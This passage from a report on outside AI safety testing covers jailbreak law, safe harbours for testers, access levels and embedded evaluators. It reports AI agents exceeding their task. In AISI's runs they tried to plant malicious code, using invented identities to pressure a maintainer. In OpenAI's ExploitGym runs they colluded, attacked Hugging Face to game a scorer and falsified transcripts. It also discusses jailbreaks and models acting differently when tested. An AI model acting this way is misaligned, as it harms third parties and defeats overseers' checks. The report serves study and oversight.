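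- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. They don't require a key or password, and a user can comply by waiting.
- **Safeguards.** An almost endless variety of prompts gets through a model's filters, so the filters do not lock anything away. As far as the evidence showed, the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other.

Perlmutter also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but they did not say they would have evaded the suspensions if the DMCA had allowed it. Southen finished his project despite the bans. Perlmutter added that an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research it didn't cover was illegal.

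The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, agreed with much of this but still supported the exemption. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would be circumvention, and it gave more weight to academics' statements that they feared the law. It also asked the Office to interpret the security exemption as covering at least some research into biased outputs. Perlmutter declined, partly because researchers would still have needed a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

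The Library of Congress accepted Perlmutter's recommendation and refused the exemption, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. But in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed her finding that jailbreak prompts and new accounts do not by themselves violate section 1201. A tester could cite that finding in court, but a judge would not have to follow it, and Perlmutter based it on a thin record about online services. Breaking into an account system could still violate the law.

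An exemption would still have left testers exposed under the CFAA, as Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had pointed out a few months earlier in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

The next round has begun. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026), GitHub asked developers in April which section 1201 issues it should prioritise. Petitions closed on 24 August 2026. The Copyright Office has sorted the new requests into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December. The Office's overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only repair among the subjects, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research. The security exemption will probably continue, because the Office plans to recommend keeping every current exemption except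 one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider.

### Private data and illegal images

Some legal risks remain even if the developer does not object. Language models can repeat personal details from their training data. A researcher in the EU who collects those details as evidence of a leak is handling personal data and may have duties under data protection law. The company may have to decide whether the test was a data breach that it must report. HackerOne suggests that companies can reduce this uncertainty by clearly authorising research in advance, since many privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access.

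Testers face greater risk with child sexual abuse material, because testing whether an image generator will produce it can itself be a crime, and no developer can waive that law. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, protect responsible testing of illegal content. In November 2025 the British government announced a change to the law. It would let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-protection groups, test models for this material, but an independent researcher would still need authorisation.

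### How social media companies treated researchers

AI researchers have seen a social media company shut out people who studied it. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political adverts they saw. This also cut the researchers off from other Facebook data they were using to study misinformation. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under a settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

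In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later counted sexualised images made by Grok. X alleged that the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically and had violated the CFAA by using someone else's login to a data service. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X wanted to punish the group for criticising it.

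The group still had to defend itself for almost eight months. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey of researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in which a majority of respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or use of data.

AI developers have even more control over researchers than social media companies do, since most AI systems require an account and their answers are not visible to the public. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper had hacked its products to obtain evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite this accusation as a reason for researchers to worry. Perlmutter gave it little weight because OpenAI had not clearly linked it to section 1201, but a researcher could reasonably find it intimidating whichever law OpenAI had in mind.

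### Two safe harbours compared

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had long argued for a safe harbour for people who study social media. Its policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, has since supported extending the idea to AI. Longpre and colleagues divided their version into a legal safe harbour, which protects testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts. In January HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt.

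| | Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Good-faith research into any behaviour of a system in scope, even if the usage policy forbids it | Good-faith AI research, including safety bypasses and unintended outputs |
| Systems covered | Those the company lists | Those the company owns or controls, within the programme's scope |
| Tester's duties | Report promptly, keep dangerous details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid harming users, and stop if other people's data appears | Avoid harm and disclose ethically |
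| Legal promise | No legal action, including under the CFAA or DMCA, and a waiver of terms that forbid the research | No legal action, and limited exemptions from restrictive terms |
| If somebody else sues | The company makes known that the research was in good faith | The company supports the researcher |
| Accounts | Reasonable efforts not to penalise testers, with appeals and reinstatement | No separate promise in the launch announcement |
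| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides, using accepted practice if they disagree |
| Adoption | Partly by OpenAI | Each programme decides; no adopters named at launch |

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered. At that time, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it.

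Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a tester is protected, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the tester still disagree, HackerOne refers them to best practices and standards rather than to an independent referee.

The proposal attracted far more support from researchers than from companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter for it in March 2024. In June, Klyman and colleagues wrote that some companies liked the idea, but several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

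HackerOne has made it easier for companies to adopt an AI safe harbour. New programmes get its older safe harbour for security research automatically, but they have to switch on the AI version themselves, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off. Programmes that adopt it display a badge, so testers can check before they start. The launch announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in more companies inviting researchers in.

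Companies' own rules can still make it hard to gather good evidence. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy expects security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This limit is sensible for a data leak but hard to apply to a rare flaw, such as the wrong doses in the medicine leaflets.

### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up only its own rights. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action against good-faith researchers in its bounty programme or report them to the police. It also treats their work as authorised under the CFAA and DMCA. This may also help them with prosecutors, because unauthorised access is harder to prove when the owner has authorised it. But prosecutors work for the state, and GitHub cannot stop them from bringing a case.

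A developer's promise not to sue testers does not stop other companies or individuals from suing. Suppose an AI assistant uses one company's model, runs in a second company's app and reads email stored by a third. A single test could affect all three, but the model developer's promise would cover only its own part of the system. If one of the others sued, a statement from the developer that the tester had acted in good faith might help, but it would not cover the tester's legal fees.

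Testers need legislation to protect them from prosecutors. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who report vulnerabilities, provided they meet set conditions. Klyman and colleagues wanted the US Congress to add generative AI to the safe harbour for social media research proposed in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They also wanted the Defense Department to expand its AI bug bounties to cover unsafe model behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities.

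### Could attackers pose as researchers?

Attackers could use a safe harbour as an excuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what testers did, not who they claimed to be. Testers would have to justify their actions afterwards, in court if necessary, and someone who used a jailbreak for fraud would get no protection.

This answers the legal objection well, but the company still has to decide at once whether to block an account, and a biosecurity researcher may type the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

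Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to protect genuine researchers' access. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers, give them access through traceable keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary of this kind for research on Meta's data. Alternatively, companies could suspend suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent review, and reinstate genuine researchers. Vetting is safer for tests involving dangerous knowledge, but Longpre and colleagues concede that a company might choose only a few partners and exclude its critics.

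Safety testing can add risk, because a careless tester can publish a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed the flaw. This is one reason the 2024 proposal includes a period of confidentiality. Klyman and colleagues go too far in claiming that testing adds no safety risk, on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

Legal immunity for testers could also leave the people they harm without redress. If a tester extracted patients' records from a chatbot and posted them online, the patients could still sue the tester even if the company had promised not to. A law that gave testers complete immunity might prevent the patients from suing. The 2024 proposal would not protect this tester, because its conditions require testers to stop, report the leak and delete the records. As a further safeguard, a legislature could protect testers from the company's claims but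 still let injured people sue.

Perlmutter raised another concern about research on other people's servers. Large numbers of AI requests can be expensive to process, and she thought that letting outsiders use these systems without permission might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

### A legal right to data in the EU

Researchers in the EU can sometimes obtain data from a company against its wishes. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who apply to a national regulator and are approved can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

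Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. This procedure opened on 29 October 2025. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, access to data that is already public.

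The Commission can fine companies that obstruct this access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

Researchers could use Article 40's data access rights to study how Grok's images spread on X. But the article gives them no permission to jailbreak a model, and it does not cover AI services outside the designated platforms and search engines.

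## What have invited evaluators found, and what was fixed?

When a developer invites evaluators to test its system, they work under a contract, so they need a safe harbour less. The developer gives them accounts it will not ban, a contact who expects their results, and sometimes a version of the model the public cannot use. In return, they accept limits on what they test, how long they have and what they can publish.

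### From contract to publication

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what advanced AI models can do, began its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by stating that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the report before publication.

Once they have a contract, the two sides agree on which questions the evaluator will answer and which systems it will test. The tests for whether a model could help with a cyberattack differ from the tests for whether its filters would stop someone asking for that help.

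They also have to decide which version to test. Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a result for an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) may not hold for the finished product. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about risks.

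Evaluators usually begin by adjusting prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, because a badly worded test can make a capable model look harmless. Then they run the tests, fix faults in their own software and repeat as many tests as they can in the time left.

Scoring a model's results can be as hard as running the tests. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards those 20 tasks.

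The evaluator normally sends its findings to the company first. The company's engineers try to reproduce any flaws, decide which to fix and may dispute the rest. The company also checks the draft report for secrets, and some contracts let it remove them. Publication practices vary a lot. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), attributes this partly to evaluators' different positions and interests, and proposes common principles so that readers can compare results.

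### What each kind of access can rule out

Making a model fail proves that it can fail, but finding no failures proves much less, and how much less depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access into three kinds.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a clean result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
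|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or with filters switched off | Failures that the chosen prompts would trigger often | Rare failures, and behaviour that needs a prompt nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible answers, the safety filters' responses and some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | Rare failures of a kind the evaluator can specify, and abilities that a little extra training would bring out | Behaviour that neither prompts nor this extra training reveals |
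| White-box | Also read and change all the model's internal activity, and test its filters separately | Many hidden abilities that testing by prompts would miss | Anything that current methods of examining a model cannot detect |

Black-box access can include more than the public gets. If a model scores badly on a test of biological knowledge, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to answer. Evaluators can often tell which by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. By this classification, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it could read the chain of thought and use a version the public could not. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

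Grey-box access helps with rare failures because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. If a harmful three-word answer has probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5% at each step, the model will give it about once in 1,000 runs:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

An evaluator who can see these numbers can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. With black-box access, they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the calculation covers only the wording they checked, and the model might express the same harmful advice in thousands of ways.

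Evaluators with white-box access can also search inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour, such as patterns associated with lying. Developers worry that this much access would help someone steal or copy the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could usually reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

Their proposal combines access to the model with information about it, such as its training data and the company's own test results. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They based these levels on earlier research and discussions with experts, so the proposal does not show how many more flaws each level would uncover.

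### Who decides what to test?

Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, starts with what a developer needs from outsiders. They can confirm a company's work by rerunning its tests, checking its methods or reviewing the reasoning behind its safety claims. They can use their own methods to test whether its conclusions are robust. They can also supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. The developer chooses when to bring them in and how deeply they look. The Forum says the guidance describes emerging practice among its members and does not set standards.

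Confirming a company's work is cheaper and requires less trust, but an outsider who reruns a badly designed test may get the same misleading answer. Reviewing the method could reveal that a supposed test of bioweapon skills measures textbook microbiology, but it would not catch a mistake in the software that ran the test.

*Best Practice* is a 2026 guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and then check that the test measures it. It warns against public tests whose questions a model may have seen in training, and recommends checking automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers.

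The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out the kinds of testing in the three cases below, which are attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is closer to those cases. It covers safeguards as well as capabilities, and notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that works for days with tools and internet access needs a different kind of test.

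### Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in their systems. Both companies had agreed to the testing voluntarily.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

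CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but after more work it found an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI writes that it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

Microsoft took about five months to finish fixing EchoLeak. The flaws were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is faster, but CAISI's report had clear advantages. It went to people who were already working with the testers, and its attack worked half the time, which made it easy to reproduce.

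AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. The teams met roughly weekly, and AISI retested after OpenAI made changes.

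AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training for its classifiers. It does not say how many vulnerabilities it fixed or how long each fix took. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

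Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard it had also opened to public attack in early 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks and other ways past the classifiers, some found before release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of vulnerabilities. It restructured the safeguard in response to another finding, because a patch would have stopped one attack and left similar ones open. When it published the account, it was still using a more recent jailbreak to make improvements. The account does not give repair times.

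Testers could see the classifiers' scores, a form of grey-box access, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. Anthropic found that this deeper access helped testers discover more complex flaws. It also valued its bug bounties, which bring in a larger and more varied set of reports.

Nearly all these details come from the two companies, which had good reason to present the partnership as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US government's short statement, confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for specifics. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the tests led to fixes, but they have no list of the flaws that were left unfixed.

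### The 122 runs of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models through them 122 times in total. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. When they reviewed the records, they found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, beginning on 25 July.

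In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

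| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to which model is safest. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have about a 39% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

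AISI also accepted part of the blame. A mistake in some task descriptions led agents to the false conclusion that they could not solve the exercise without going outside its scope. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake is only a partial explanation. AISI's monitoring was not designed to watch the tests as they ran, and AISI was too slow to reassess the risk of open internet access as models improved.

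Accounts differ on what the agents had been told. AISI writes that it did not specifically instruct them to avoid such uses of the internet, and Out-Law, a legal news service, reports the same, citing AISI's technical report. But according to Country News, OpenAI said that both of its agent's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt forbade. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the prompt set a general limit without mentioning particular conduct online. The difference matters because ignoring an explicit ban is worse than exceeding vague instructions.

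In this case the evaluator, AISI, had to do most of the fixing. It told GitHub, where much of the activity had taken place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. Anthropic began its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed an incident involving a second outside tester and called for better shared standards for test environments.

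### The Hugging Face breach

A larger incident began while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in early July 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to communicate, and on 11 July they began a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). During that week, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

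On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The researchers would answer seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

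The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which they already had. The extra time let the researchers correct mistakes. For example, they had thought a name that recurred in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it belonged to an agent.

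They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's early explanation, reported by The Decoder, was that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked another company partly to get round this check, which OpenAI had not switched on. If Wijk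 and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have weakened it.

The researchers described several limits to their evidence. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently as small experiments, and the researchers might have missed more skilful falsification. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

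The evaluators could not test the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigation therefore gives a detailed account of what the agents did, but no independent evidence that OpenAI has fixed the causes.

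### What a good result leaves open

Evaluators who test a model before release often have very little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that one to three weeks is often only enough to find obvious problems, because evaluators lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period takes more of the company's staff time and may delay the release. It also increases the chance that the model will change before the public gets it.

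A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown low rates of deception, but evaluators could not be sure whether it was honest or had recognised the test. Reading its chain of thought or full records of the company's internal tests may help, but neither settles the question.

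The error can also run the other way. AISI could not tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the exercise was fictional. An agent that thinks a victim is imaginary may do things it would not do otherwise. This does not reduce the harm to a real victim, but it makes the 10 runs a weak basis for predicting what the same model would do at work in an office.

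Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, in versions of the models that nobody can buy. In its earlier work with OpenAI, AISI could find flaws that would be much harder for a real attacker to discover, because it had tools and information that an attacker would lack. Such tests are much more useful for finding out what could go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

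Evaluators can narrow this gap by testing several versions of the same system. In 2025, Anthropic gave the government testers versions with no safeguards, some safeguards and all safeguards. Results from the first indicate what the model could do if every safeguard failed, and results from the last are closer to what a customer would encounter.

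## What can evaluators working inside an AI company see and publish?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack started with transcripts OpenAI had selected, and had to notice for themselves that some were missing. Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff, are more likely to notice such gaps. They can study unreleased models, read the company's own test results and ask the people who ran the tests what a strange result means.

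Evaluators can find flaws even during a short stay. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A researcher with an ordinary account could not have run this test, because customers have no contact with those systems.

Evaluators who see a company's secrets face limits on what they can publish. The company writes or negotiates those limits, and it also decides which evaluators get access.

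### The September pledges

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what such evaluations would need to be credible.

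The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and free to speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process should have a time limit and should protect only certain interests, including intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
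- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can stay closed to them.

The exception for intellectual property is large, because the facts that explain why a model is dangerous may also be worth money to a competitor. A company could withhold such facts and still meet the letter's conditions.

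The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, three non-profits that evaluate AI. The staff signed in a personal capacity, but their employers could gain work or influence from the arrangement they recommended. This interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and many signatories didn't share it.

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Evaluators can use the standard to document the terms they worked under, so that readers can compare evaluations. It is voluntary, and according to the letter, such conditions still needed to be standardised and enforced.

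### How much can an auditor take on trust?

In January 2026, before the pledges, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice, and thought the most advanced developers could soon reach level 2. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, talk to staff and examine the company as a whole, so they can test more of its claims themselves. Level 3 requires deeper and more continuous checking, and level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Neither was feasible yet in January, because both depended on methods that still had to be developed.

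Level 4 has to rule out deception because people would use it where the parties don't trust each other and a false assurance would do serious harm, as in a treaty between rival governments. A dishonest company could show the auditor one model while using another, remove records before handing over the rest, or train a model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. More interviews and documents from the same company would not reliably expose any of this. The auditor would need evidence the company could not fake, such as trustworthy measurements from the computers themselves.

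An embedded evaluator with a company laptop can catch mistakes, wishful thinking and clumsy omissions, which are probably much more common than elaborate fraud. But even in the company's office, they see it through systems it controls, so it could still hide an elaborate fraud from them.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, covered the terms Anthropic eventually announced. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

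Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which offers access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

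SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. For now, Anthropic can block SecureBio from publishing on the subject.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It also states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits poorly with the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter test because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Its evaluators may do excellent work, but the firm benefits if customers trust Claude.

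OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model cheats to get a high score). Transluce warns that its access is not "employee-level". The table compares these two arrangements with METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research, which had separate terms.

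| | METR's study of Anthropic's research | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff | Six | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems | Internal data on training, computing power, test scores and AI use | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
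| Staff contact | About 15 interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | On-site work, with an OpenAI contact for disagreements |
| Limits on access | Extensive but not unrestricted access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
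| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Why it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the text | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can disclose their effect | METR can object publicly | OpenAI executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
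| Payment | None; free use of models | METR accepts no payment for evaluations | None; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |

Accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts METR's embedded team. CNA reports that the team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. Both may be true. Evaluators who have to leave out a fact they have seen can still warn readers that it affected their conclusion, but if they never saw it, they may not know a warning is needed.

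Transluce has more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce controls its own report, and will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore compare what Transluce found with what OpenAI allowed it to publish. This is a useful check on OpenAI's executives, but the committee is part of the organisation under review, and the public has to rely on the committee to act.

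The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is harder to defend as a way of protecting individual secrets, because it covers every result from those models, however carefully Transluce words its findings. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a serious problem may exist in a system that Transluce can test but not discuss publicly. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

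### How fast is Anthropic's research moving?

METR used this kind of access to study Anthropic. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI. If each model helps build its successor, new abilities could arrive before anyone has time to test them or prepare safeguards. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help.

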